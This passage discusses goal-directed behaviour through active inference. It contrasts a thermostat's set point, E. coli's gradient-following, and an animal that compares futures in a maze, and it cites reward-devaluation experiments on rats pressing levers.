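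Byrnes also contrasts the thermostat with a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. The computer produces a signal now that is meant to match a later event, while the thermostat's "prediction" is only a way of describing its set point. Nothing in the thermostat compares possible futures, so G plays no role in how it operates. The thermostat has a goal in a derived sense, because someone built it to keep a room warm, and we can call it broken when it doesn't.

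The gut bacterium *E. coli* climbs a sugar gradient by swimming in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Its chemical memory could therefore carry graded information about whether it is heading the right way, unlike the two-position switch. Whether this memory follows Bayes' rule for realistic gradients is an empirical question.

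The bacterium can make mistakes. Some chemicals resemble sugars closely enough to attract *E. coli*, although it can't use them as food. If we inferred its preferences from where it gathers, we would conclude that it had satisfied them. But it has failed by the standard of function, since selection preserved this way of swimming because it usually led to food. Even so, the bacterium responds to its recent past and doesn't evaluate sequences of future actions. We can explain the purpose of its behaviour without supposing that it expects to minimise G.

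The animal in the maze does compare futures. Within active inference, the abstract of *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, which *refinement of active inference agency ontology* reproduces, similarly separates reactive behaviour from that of agents that model the consequences of their actions. It reserves "intentional" for agents driven by a preferred endpoint among hidden states. By these definitions, the thermostat is reactive, and an animal that goes to the sign to reach the food later may be acting intentionally.

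We can test whether a real animal is like this by changing what it wants without changing what it believes. Suppose the sign has pointed left, so at a precision of 1 the animal would enter the left arm with probability 0.841. If we then feed it until it no longer cares about finding food, both log preferences become 0, G is 1.609 for every option, and the probability drops to 0.25. An animal that went left out of habit would still go left just as often.

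Psychologists have run this kind of test on rats that had learned to press a lever for food. After the food was made unattractive by pairing it with illness, rats with moderate training pressed less, even though the lever no longer delivered any food they could learn from. Rats with much more training tended to keep pressing. The first result is good evidence that an animal's actions can depend on a goal it represents. It doesn't favour G over ordinary utility, since a utility maximiser would also stop pressing for food it no longer wanted.
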